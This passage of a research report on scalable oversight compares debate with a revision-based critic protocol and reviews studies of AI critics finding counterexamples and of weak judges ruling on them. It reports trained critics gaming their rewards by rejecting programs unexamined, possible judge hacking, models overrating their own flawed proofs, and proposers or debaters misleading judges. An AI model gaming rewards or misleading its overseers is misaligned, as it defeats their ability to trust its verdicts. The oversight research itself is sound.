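Most of the following template comes from Lakatos and from recent AI systems for mathematics, but the combination and the rules marked "added" are this report's own.

1. The proposer states a claim, defines its terms and argues for it in numbered steps.
2. The critic objects by naming a case in which the claim fails or a step that fails.
3. The judge, or a program that the judge trusts, checks that one objection.
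4. The proposer may dispute the result of the check, withdraw the claim or issue a new version. A new version must state what has changed, including any change to a definition, and the old version remains refuted (added).
5. Every confirmed counterexample goes into a record, and the judge or program retests each new version against the whole record. For each old case, the record shows whether the new version gets it right or no longer covers it (added).

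The exchange ends when the critic has no further objection or the parties reach a limit on the number of versions (added). The judge then accepts or rejects the last version.

Consider again the function `largest`, which starts with `best` at 0 and replaces it whenever it reads a larger number. The proposer claims that the function returns the largest number in any non-empty list of integers, and gives this argument:

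1. After each number the function reads, `best` is the largest number so far.
2. The function reads the whole list.
3. So `best` ends up as the largest number in the list.

Numbering the steps lets the critic challenge a specific one. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has long recommended writing proofs as a strict hierarchy of small steps because this helps expose errors. The style also makes proofs long, and Corneli and colleagues quote a referee who found it "very tedious". A judge who reads only the disputed steps would avoid most of the tedium.

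The critic names the list `[-3, -1]` and the first step, since `best` is still 0 after the function has read −3. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) uses a more detailed form for objections. Its AI reviewer has to give each objection's type and severity, the part of the statement it concerns, its consequence, and what evidence or revision would settle it. The reviewer can't call a conjecture wrong without recording an objection that defeats it as stated. This discourages vague disapproval, but the form doesn't require a counterexample, and the template doesn't always require one either. Kappa objected that nobody had shown how to find the right order for removing triangles, naming a step but no case. Such objections can be correct and important, but a weak judge has nothing to run or count to check them.

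The judge can check the list just by running the function. For conjectures in mathematics, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recommends that one model propose counterexamples and an independent module check them. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) has a language model find a counterexample in ordinary language and then write a formal proof that it works.

The check is less independent in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), where a language model attempted 200 randomly sampled conjectures in three passes. It produced 70 proposed counterexamples and 55 proofs, which a fresh instance of the same model reviewed. The reviewer accepted everything from the third pass and 80–85% of the results from the first two. Two instances of one model probably miss many of the same errors, so these acceptance rates are weak evidence that the results are correct. The experimenters also asked whether the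 people who posed a conjecture might have meant to exclude the counterexample without saying so. A proposer that has defined its terms in advance has less room to claim an unstated exclusion.

Once the check has confirmed the objection, the proposer could restrict the claim to lists of positive numbers, as Beta would. That version is true but unnecessarily narrow. Lemma-incorporation gives a broader version that is also true. The function actually keeps in `best` the larger of 0 and the largest number so far, so the claim holds for every list that contains at least one non-negative number, including `[-3, 5]`.

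When a proposer can't repair a step, it can at least show the judge where the gap is. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, a prompt asks for a council of AI graders to find the gaps in a proof. The revised proof then fills each remaining gap with a clearly stated conjecture, using as few conjectures as possible. Proving those conjectures would complete the proof.

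The proposer might prefer to keep the claim and change the program, for instance by starting `best` at −1 instead of 0. The function now correctly returns −1 for `[-3, -1]` and passes the retest, but it also returns −1 for `[-3, -2]`, which is wrong. Retesting against past failures, as in counterexample-guided program synthesis, prevents old errors from returning, but it can't show that a revision has fixed the cause, so the critic has to search again after every change.

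Marking the cases that a claim no longer covers addresses another problem, which is that a proposer could survive every objection by narrowing the claim a little more each time. If the supervisor asked whether the function works on every list, the answer is still no, even if the narrower claim is true. Lakatos's procedure also includes rechecking whatever people had inferred from the refuted claim, which matters if the supervisor has already relied on that claim.

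### How it differs from other protocols

The table compares the template with debate, consultancy and one-shot critique, in which a critic comments once and the proposer can't reply. The rows for the other protocols describe their basic forms, and the template's row follows from the synthesis above.

| Protocol | May the claim change? | What counts as an objection? | Who wins? | What must the judge read? |
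|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Yes, as a new version with the changes stated | A case where the claim fails, or a numbered step that fails | Nobody overall; the judge upholds or rejects each objection and then rules on the last version | The current claim, the disputed cases and steps, and the record |
| Debate | No | Anything a debater says against the other side | The debater whose side the judge takes | Both sides' statements |
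| Consultancy | No | None, though some versions let the judge ask questions | The consultant, if the judge accepts its answer | The consultant's case |
| One-shot critique | No | Any flaw the critic reports | Nobody; the judge decides whether the flaw matters | The answer and the critique |

These protocols overlap. Kenton and colleagues' version of debate, for example, is close to one-shot critique, except that the critic gains when the judge decides against the proposer.

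Letting the claim change is most useful when the first answer is nearly right. A debate about `largest` would end with the judge deciding that the function is faulty. With the template, the judge would also learn when the function can be trusted. But revision also gives a dishonest or careless proposer more attempts, so the template limits the number of versions. Suppose the critic has a 90% chance of catching each false version, independently of the others. A proposer that submits false versions until one gets past the critic would succeed within ten attempts with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

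A judge who reads only the disputed steps accepts the rest of the argument without checking it, because the critic raised no objection. The judge in a debate often depends on the debaters in the same way, but a long list of settled objections could make the template's verdict look more thorough than it is.

### The nearest experiment

A brief search in December 2026 found no experiment that had run the whole protocol with AI systems and a judge weaker than the proposer. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with a system modelled on the history of Euler's formula. One program, the conjecturing agent, looks for formulas that fit data about surfaces made of triangles. In the simplest experiments, some of the surfaces are equivalent to a sphere and others to a ring. A second program, the skeptical agent, controls how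 much weight each surface has, so it can test a formula that works for spheres by giving rings more weight. When an automated prover proves a formula and the formula passes some checks for being non-trivial, the conjecturing agent gets its largest reward and the skeptical agent gets an equally large penalty.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested whether the system would discover the first Betti number, which mathematicians developed to explain why V − E + F varies. For these surfaces, it is twice the number of tunnels. The researchers supplied neither the Betti number nor V − E + F ready-made, but the full system found both and related them correctly. Of the statements it proved, 12.7% used at least one of the two, compared with 5.9% without the skeptical agent and 7.0% without the reward for provable statements. The conjecturing agent's formula search never found them when run without training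 or either kind of feedback.

These results support Lakatos's view that useful concepts come from attempts at proof and attention to awkward cases, but they are only indirect evidence about oversight. The skeptical agent never states a checkable objection, and the conjecturing agent can't redefine "surface" to escape a counterexample. Above all, persuasion has no effect on the prover, so the system has no weak judge to mislead. A test of the template would need to put a fallible judge in the prover's place and compare how many wrong answers that judge accepts under the template and under debate, for the same amount of reading.

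## The critic: finding counterexamples and learning to criticise

The critic in the template has to find a case where the claim fails, such as the list `[-3, -1]` for `largest`. Programming contests are a good place to test whether language models can do this. Contestants submit programs that should work on every permitted input, but many fail only on a few unusual inputs, and a computer can check any input a critic proposes.

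### Breaking programs that look right

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs from the contest site Codeforces. A model reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes a script that prints an input. Software checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, then runs both the wrong program and a correct one on it. The model succeeds if the outputs differ.

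The researchers chose programs whose faults are hard to find. They preferred those that had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them, and they discarded any that a minute of random testing could break. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke 8.6% of the remaining programs. Its score barely changed when the prompt included worked examples (8.9%) or a correct solution to the problem (9.3%), and it did no better when it could run code before answering.

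The same model could probably have solved about 48.7% of the problems itself. Sinha and colleagues estimated this from its contest rating. Under the rating formula, a model rated r solves a problem rated p with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(p-r)/400}}$$

This gives a solving rate of 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the problem's rating is 400 points higher. Sinha and colleagues conclude that finding the fault in a subtly wrong solution can be harder than solving the problem. That would be bad for oversight, because a critic no stronger than the proposer would miss most of the proposer's subtle mistakes. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the solving rate is an estimate and the researchers chose the incorrect programs because they were hard to break. A more telling result is that seeing a correct solution hardly helped the models, which suggests that they lacked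 a skill specific to finding faults.

Newer models do much better. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) uses programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site where users can attack one another's accepted solutions. Its hard set has 1,046 programs that passed all the standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. Gemini 3 Pro broke 44% of these at the first attempt. It broke 60% of the programs for problems it could solve and 30% of the others. These figures imply that it could solve the problems behind about 48% of the programs, only slightly more than the share it broke. The 30% is encouraging for oversight because it shows that a critic can expose faults in work it could not have done itself.

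*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores on this set. Claude Opus 4.8 found counterexamples to 67% of the programs and GPT-5.5 to 77%, each on the first attempt and without running any code. An older model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 20% in both papers, so their results are probably comparable.

Repeated attempts also help. Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of a sample of 100 programs from the hard set when it had up to 100 attempts at each. If every attempt had had an independent 44% chance of success, ten attempts would have broken nearly all of them. Seven programs survived all 100 attempts, so some faults are far harder to find than average. Xu and colleagues found that programs that survived repeated attempts typically needed a very specific input to break them, or used randomness in a way that would make them hard even for an expert to break.

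Models can also find faults that people have missed. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B many attempts to find faults in 5,060 programs that had full marks and no known fault, and it found faults in more than 10% of them. The rate for accepted programs in general is probably lower, because Xu and colleagues chose more programs from problems where users had already found many faults.

### Disproving mathematical statements

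Training a model to refute mathematical claims takes a large supply of false ones. *Learning to Disprove* produces them by removing conditions from proved theorems. Suppose a theorem says that every x with properties H₁ and H₂ also has property C. Without H₁, the claim is that every x with H₂ has C. If the theorem needed H₁, this new claim is false, and refuting it means proving that

$$\exists x\,\big(H_2(x) \wedge \neg C(x)\big)$$

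This is lemma-incorporation in reverse. For Euler's formula, such a problem might drop the condition that all faces be simply connected, and the model would have to find a counterexample such as the crested cube.

Software made about 575,000 such problems from about 322,000 theorems, taken from libraries of formal mathematics and AI-written proofs. It first deleted any condition that the theorem's existing proof didn't use. Some of the problems still have no answer, because a proof can use a condition that the theorem doesn't need.

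Two fairly small models then work in turn. The first reasons about the problem in ordinary language and proposes a counterexample. The second proves that the counterexample works, writing the proof in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. The models learn from their successes, but they have very few on hard problems, so *Learning to Disprove* gives partial credit. A counterexample must violate the condition that was dropped, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A proof of the full counterexample counts for 0.8, and a proof that the proposed example violates the dropped condition counts for 0.2. In the polyhedron example, the drilled cube would earn only the 0.2, because its ring-shaped faces violate the dropped condition but its total is still 2.

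With partial credit, the models solved about 49% of held-out problems at the first attempt, compared with 43% without it. At the first attempt, they also solved 222 of 1,058 textbook problems translated into Lean, while the best existing model solved 127. Some of the translations contain mistakes, so a perfect score may not be possible.

Lean confirms that a counterexample exists, but not that the proof used the one proposed. The second model often ignored the first model's proposal, so the first model could get credit for a bad idea. This makes training less efficient, but it matters less to a judge, since the proof refutes the claim whichever example it uses. The judge must still know that the Lean statement means the same as the original claim, and critics can help check this. On the first attempt, the trained models found counterexamples to 174 of about 3,000 faulty Lean versions of correct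 theorems.

### Critics that object to everything

Every program in REFUTE and in the Universal Online Judge test is wrong, so neither test penalises a critic for always objecting. Such a critic would be a nuisance to a judge who also has to assess correct answers.

Training can produce this kind of critic. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on false statements from undergraduate algebra and analysis. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate correct counterexamples. Before this stage it recognised 27% of a set of true theorems as true. Afterwards it recognised none of them and confidently offered counterexamples to true theorems. When the prompt only asked whether a statement was true or false, the score fell less, from 36% to 21%.

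In the second stage, the model proposed its own counterexamples, and a program tested them and supplied the reward. When the program rewarded only working counterexamples, the model came to recognise 65% of the true theorems, and its success rate at refuting false statements rose from 35% to 50%. With partial credit, the model refuted false statements at the same 50% rate but recognised only 34% of the true theorems. This reward gave some credit for any example that met a statement's conditions, even if the conclusion also held and the example refuted nothing.

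*Learning to Disprove* also gives partial credit. Its tests count only successful refutations, so they would not show whether its models had developed the same habit. Even if the models had, Lean would reject their false counterexamples before a judge saw them.

Deng and colleagues tested critics on 900 programs, a third of them correct, for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. For each program, the critic gives a verdict and an explanation. If it rejects the program, it normally also supplies an input that should break it. The table gives results for the harder contest levels.

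| Critic | Wrong programs broken | Correct programs not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 32% |
| Arbiter | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, able to run code | 46% | 39% |

Arbiter is the critic that Deng and colleagues made by training the Qwen model in the last row. Even the strong critics here rejected between a fifth and a third of the correct programs.

Their first attempt at training failed. They rewarded the model only for the right verdict, and 85% of the training programs were wrong, so it could collect most of the reward by rejecting programs without examining them. The reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also almost stopped running tests, going from 4.9 tool uses per program to less than one.

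The final version of the reward gives the critic only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program and 0.75 more for an input that breaks it. The rest of the maximum reward of 1 comes from smaller amounts for a script that runs, an input that obeys the rules and the right type of failure. The critic gets the full 1 for correctly accepting a program, without further evidence, because no single input can show that a program is correct. This training raised the share of wrong programs that the critic broke from 41% to 63% across all the test sets, and raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 71% to 87% on the mixed set of 900 programs.

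Deng and colleagues also tried an extra penalty for accepting a wrong program. On the harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the critic accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out. A developer who fears wrong acceptances more than wrong rejections, as Elasky and colleagues do, might keep it, though the 14-point loss is large compared with the three-point gain.

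### Critics that write in words

Many flaws have no counterexample that anyone can run. For instance, a summary can leave out the main point, or a proof can skip a step. The critic has to describe flaws like these.

OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) was an early attempt to train models to write critiques, mainly of summaries. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that people who saw the critiques next to a summary found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. The OpenAI researchers also compared how well a model could detect that an answer was flawed with how well it could describe the flaw. Their measurements suggested that even large models could detect some flaws that their critiques didn't mention, which doesn't help a judge who sees only the critiques.

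Similarly, a model can sometimes repair a wrong program without being able to find a counterexample to it. Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to do both for 216 wrong programs, and in 19% of cases it managed only the repair. They suspect that models sometimes recognise a common mistake by its form. A model might change `(a-b)%m` to `(a-b+m)%m`, a standard precaution against negative remainders, without being able to construct an input that makes `a` smaller than `b`.

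In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained a code critic called CriticGPT, partly on programs in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than people paid to review code. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. A critic that mentions every suspicion tends to catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

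That filter depends on people who can recognise an invented flaw when they see one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to do the filtering for mathematical proofs. They began with mathematicians, who scored AI-written proofs of competition problems. A complete proof got 1, one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0. The critic, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score s′. If the mathematicians' score was s, its reward is

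$$1-|s'-s|$$

This reward depends only on the score. A verifier that correctly gave a hopeless proof 0 would receive the full reward even if every problem it listed was imaginary. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score, and it gives the analysis a grade m between 0 and 1. The verifier's reward, provided it follows the required format, becomes

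$$(1-|s'-s|)\cdot m$$

An imaginary complaint that receives m = 0 now earns nothing, even when the score is right.

With this change, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained with a reward for getting high grades from it, so some of the rise could be judge hacking.

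Checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, because the checker knows where to look. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs with little or no human help. The verifier analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times and accepts or rejects it by majority. If the meta-verifier accepts enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it accepts no analysis that reports a problem, the proof gets a score of 1. Shao and colleagues discard unclear cases or send them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert opinion.

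A label of 1 from this procedure means the proof can be defended against this verifier. If the verifier misses the same flaw every time, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

Competition results are better evidence that the verdicts are sound, because human experts marked the proofs. The finished system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the system ran out of rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs the experts marked as fully correct had passed all 64 checks. When a proof was not fully correct, the system had usually identified the real gap itself.

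Shao and colleagues also found a reason to train criticism separately from proof-writing. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They corrected this by rewarding the model for honest assessments of its own work.

### Testing an objection or judging it

A judge can test a counterexample without trusting the critic, and the results for Claude Opus 4.8 in the table above show how much this helps. The harder problems came with 420 wrong programs and 210 correct ones. A judge who followed the critic's verdicts would have been right about 82% of the time. If the judge instead rejected a program only when it failed on the critic's input, the judge would accept all 210 correct programs, reject 88% of the wrong ones, and be right about 92% of the time.

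This calculation assumes that the judge can tell when a program has failed. That is easy for `largest`. For contest problems, the researchers had a correct program to compare with, but a supervisor usually doesn't. If the critic supplies its own solution for comparison, a disagreement shows that one of the programs is wrong but not which one.

Sinha and colleagues ran into this problem when they had models write a slow, simple solution to each task and search random inputs for one on which it disagreed with the suspect program. On average, 35% of searches ended with a false counterexample, and in 86% of those cases the model's own simple solution was wrong. Today's models would make fewer such mistakes, but a judge without a trusted answer would still have to decide which program was correct. Counterexamples are therefore most useful to a weak judge when the failure is obvious once someone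 points to it.

A working counterexample also doesn't prove that the critic understands the fault. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's explanations against the programs. The input supplied with the explanation broke the program for 72% of the correct explanations and 10% of the wrong or empty ones. When a counterexample works, the judge has good reason to take the explanation seriously, but should reject the program because it failed the test, not because of the explanation.

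A purely verbal critique can't be checked by running it, so the judge has to decide whether it is true and whether it matters. This can be hard even for experts. Recchia and colleagues collected sound and flawed reasoning from medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. They tested whether a reader could tell the two apart, and whether the reader could also name the flaw that the reference experts had identified. The table shows how human experts did.

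| Material | Right about whether it was flawed | Named the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical exam questions | 58% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a Python program works | 92% | 60% |
| Legal arguments, sentence by sentence | 90% | 59% |
| Arguments about surgery, sentence by sentence | 91% | 85% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar, sentence by sentence | 92% | 87% |

A language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw, so some of the gap may come from experts who noticed a different real problem or described the same one differently. But experts also disagreed about whether there was a problem at all: in the surgical arguments, one reviewer objected to 20% of the sentences while the other found nothing wrong with them. Recchia and colleagues left these sentences out of their tests, but a judge in a live exchange would have to rule on them.

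The AI models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, showed a similar gap. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as the best models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at naming the error. Skill also varied by field. Almost every model did better than an individual clinician on the medical questions, but all fell well short of the experts on Lojban. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the strongest critics of code, did poorly on law. These scores are old, but they give reason to doubt that a critic trained on programs and proofs, which are easy to check, will be equally good at criticising a legal argument.

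The hardest arguments to criticise were those that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The human experts named the reference flaw in these arguments only 26% of the time, and the models often missed it too. Lakatos would have called these flaws local. Gamma also exposed a local flaw with his triangle, but he could point to the triangle on the blackboard. When the critic has only words, a bad argument is much harder to catch if its conclusion is true.

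## The judge: when an objection leads to a better verdict

A critic can find a real flaw without changing the verdict, because the judge may not understand, believe or check the objection. Researchers have measured how much objections help a weak judge, mostly by prompting language models to argue rather than training them to debate.

The first clear gains came from experiments in which the judge lacked information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can quote that evidence, so the judge only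 has to read it.

Quoting more of a proof won't help a judge who can't follow it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by Kenton and others, included mathematics, code and logic problems where the AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

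### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps in some of these cases and not in others. In each test, a strong model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged. The proposer and critic never had to argue for an answer they hadn't chosen. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In debate, the critic first said whether it agreed with the answer, and then both sides spoke for two rounds. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer for two rounds.

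They scored the judges by macro-F1, which a judge can't inflate by accepting everything. To score rejections, let p be the share of rejected answers that really were wrong, and r the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Acceptances get a score the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge that accepts every answer from a proposer that is right 74% of the time scores 0.85 for acceptances but 0 for rejections, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

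The table shows how many points of macro-F1 (out of 100) judges gained when they saw a debate instead of a consultancy.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
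| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero, though gains of up to three to five points could have gone undetected. In the other three pairs, wrong acceptances fell from 16–28% of all verdicts to 8–19%, while wrong rejections hardly changed.

When Opus 4.5 judged the puzzles from the proposed grid alone, it wrongly rejected 21% of all answers and wrongly accepted 16%. After it heard the proposer's defence, wrong rejections fell to 2.5%, but wrong acceptances rose to 28%. The defence helped the judge recognise right answers that it could not have found itself, but it also made wrong answers more convincing. When a critic took part as well, wrong acceptances fell to 18.5% and wrong rejections stayed low.

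### Why debate helped only some judges

Debate helped in only three of the five pairs. The debaters in all five were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that skill alone can't explain the difference. A better predictor was the critic's lead over the judge in telling right answers from wrong ones, when the judge saw the answer without any arguments. The critic had a clear lead in the three pairs where debate helped. In the other two, the critic in the smallest Qwen pair led by only 0.7 points, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge.

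The judges also differed in whether they checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read sampled transcripts and record whether the judge did any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in 88–100% of their correct verdicts, in both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate. No human checked Claude's classifications, but the gpt-oss drop is too large to be explained by classification errors.

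With only five pairs, these explanations are still hypotheses. The critic's lead and the judge's checking failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A follow-up supports the idea that the lead matters. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The new judge was no better at judging debates but much better at judging consultancies, so there was less for a critic to add.

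A simpler prompt for the original judge had a similar effect and halved the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer and test the program itself, which sometimes led it to report bugs that didn't exist. In one case, it rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed. Its stated reason was that an index of −1 would overwrite the last item in a list, but the line just above prevented this.

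In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's view scored about as well as the critic. Going by the published error counts, a judge that simply copied the Qwen critic's verdict would have been wrong about 10.7% of the programs, while the real judge was wrong about 12.1%. On the puzzles, copying the critic would have raised the error rate from 8% to 9% with Gemini and from 19% to 22% with Opus. So the judges' own checking added little to the verdict of a critic that was trying to be right. Checking should matter far more when the critic is careless or deceptive, but none of these critics had been told to deceive.

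### Two objections in detail

In one programming task, the input is two numbers, n and s. The program must build a tree with n vertices whose subtree sizes add up to s, or answer "No" if there is no such tree. The subtree of a vertex consists of that vertex and everything below it. The root's subtree contains all n vertices, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible total is

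$$n+(n-1)=2n-1$$

A star, in which every other vertex is attached directly to the root, has exactly this total. The proposer's program rejected a total s as too small only when s was less than n, so for n = 3 and s = 3 it answered "Yes" and built a star, whose total is 5.

Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial case, filled a table with ticks, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic raised the lower bound of 2n − 1. The judge derived the bound for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. The judge only had to do a short calculation and trace the program on one small input, without knowing how to solve the problem.

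The other case is less straightforward than its published description. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) presents it as a judge ignoring a correct counterexample. In the task, a walker moves on an infinite grid of points, one unit at a time, horizontally or vertically. The question is how many points you must block to stop anyone walking from a point within distance n of the centre to a point farther away. The problem statement gives the answers 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3. The proposer's program returns four times the smallest power of two that is at least n, which matches all three.

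The critic objected that the program fails for n = 0, where the right answer is 1. The judge dismissed the objection because the code handles n = 0 as a special case. The judge was right, since the code in the transcript published by Elasky and colleagues prints 1 when n is 0. Elasky and colleagues mistakenly report that the code has no such special case and that the objection was correct.

The program is still wrong. For n of 1 or more, the right answer is $4\lfloor\sqrt{2}\,n\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. For n = 4 this gives 20, but the program prints 16. Nobody in the debate noticed, because everyone had accepted the proposer's formula. The critic cited the formula as correct and objected only that the program computed something else. The judge used the formula to check the program's output, so for n = 10 it expected 64 and marked the program's 64 correct, when the right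 answer is 56.

Many of the wrong verdicts in these experiments have this cause. Elasky and colleagues found that in 89–100% of wrong acceptances on the puzzles, the judge had checked the answer against the proposer's rule without testing the rule itself. In 35–70% of wrong acceptances on code, the judge ran through only the test cases that the proposer or critic had supplied. A judge who can check only a few things is especially vulnerable to this. Someone defending the function `largest` could invite the judge to try `[3, 7, 5]`. The function correctly returns 7, but this doesn't show how it handles negative numbers. The judge may still come away more confident than before, so a few checks chosen by the proposer can be worse than none.

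### One critique or a longer exchange

Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter version of debate, in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94–99% of the time, and macro-F1 did not differ measurably. For the larger Qwen pair, the short version cost about 2 cents per problem and the full debate about 6. Using a second consultant instead of a critic did not clearly help the larger pair's judge and made the smaller pair's judge worse.

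A proposer's reply may not settle a dispute even when the critic is wrong, though this is where replies might be expected to help most. Critics objected to correct answers in 3–11% of the programming debates. In one of these, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updates a counter, so it got the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic repeated its faulty trace. Because the judge traced programs by reading them instead of running them, it had to decide which trace to believe. Running the program once would have settled the dispute.

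These results suggest that extra rounds of argument about a fixed answer do little to improve the judge's verdict. They are weaker evidence about the exchanges Lakatos described, because the proposer in these debates could not change its answer. They also don't show whether later rounds would be useful in training.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* started with no strong opinion about the question, so the experiment could not test for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Carro and colleagues tested judges who had prior beliefs, in five experiments with 507 people in total. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three statements of at most 100 words. The researchers grouped the questions so that a false general belief would lead to specific mistakes. For example, someone who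 thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with research into them.

Correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not rise after consultancy. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group and finished about nine points ahead. The percentages imply that one group had only about 90 people and the other about 80, so a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

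Other results from the human judges may help in designing a protocol. Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right, and 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were correct. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another afterwards added nothing.

For AI judges, the results depended on the model. Most of the larger models already knew the relevant facts and chose correctly more than 84% of the time before any debate, which left little room for improvement. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that may be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that is almost certainly not due to chance.

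Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. This may not show much about stubbornness. They had told each judge to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and models may differ in which instruction they give more weight. The drop in Gemma's accuracy is more worrying for a developer who wants to automate the judge, since nobody had told Gemma what to believe.

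### Does the truth persuade better?

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues found support for this claim in debates where the judges could not see the text. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. If persuasive skill had helped debaters defend false answers as much as true ones, accuracy should not have risen.

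Carro and colleagues' results point the other way. They put copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on panels, gave some true beliefs and others false ones in their instructions, and had them discuss a debate they had all read. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 25.8% of cases and a wrong one in 17.7%. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. When the panels mixed different models and assigned personalities, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Falsehoods may be more persuasive among identical judges, or, as Carro and colleagues also mention, the models may have held more firmly to the false beliefs in their instructions. In either case, these were discussions among judges and not debates between skilled opponents, so they are only indirect evidence about Irving's claim.

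In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics objected to correct puzzle answers less than 2% of the time, but to correct programs up to 11% of the time. It is hard to make a false puzzle rule plausible because it has to fit several worked examples that everyone can see. A false trace of a program looks much like a true one unless somebody runs the program. If this explains the difference, honesty has an advantage only where the judge can easily check a lie, and developers can increase that advantage by giving judges better tools.

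### Letting the experts settle it

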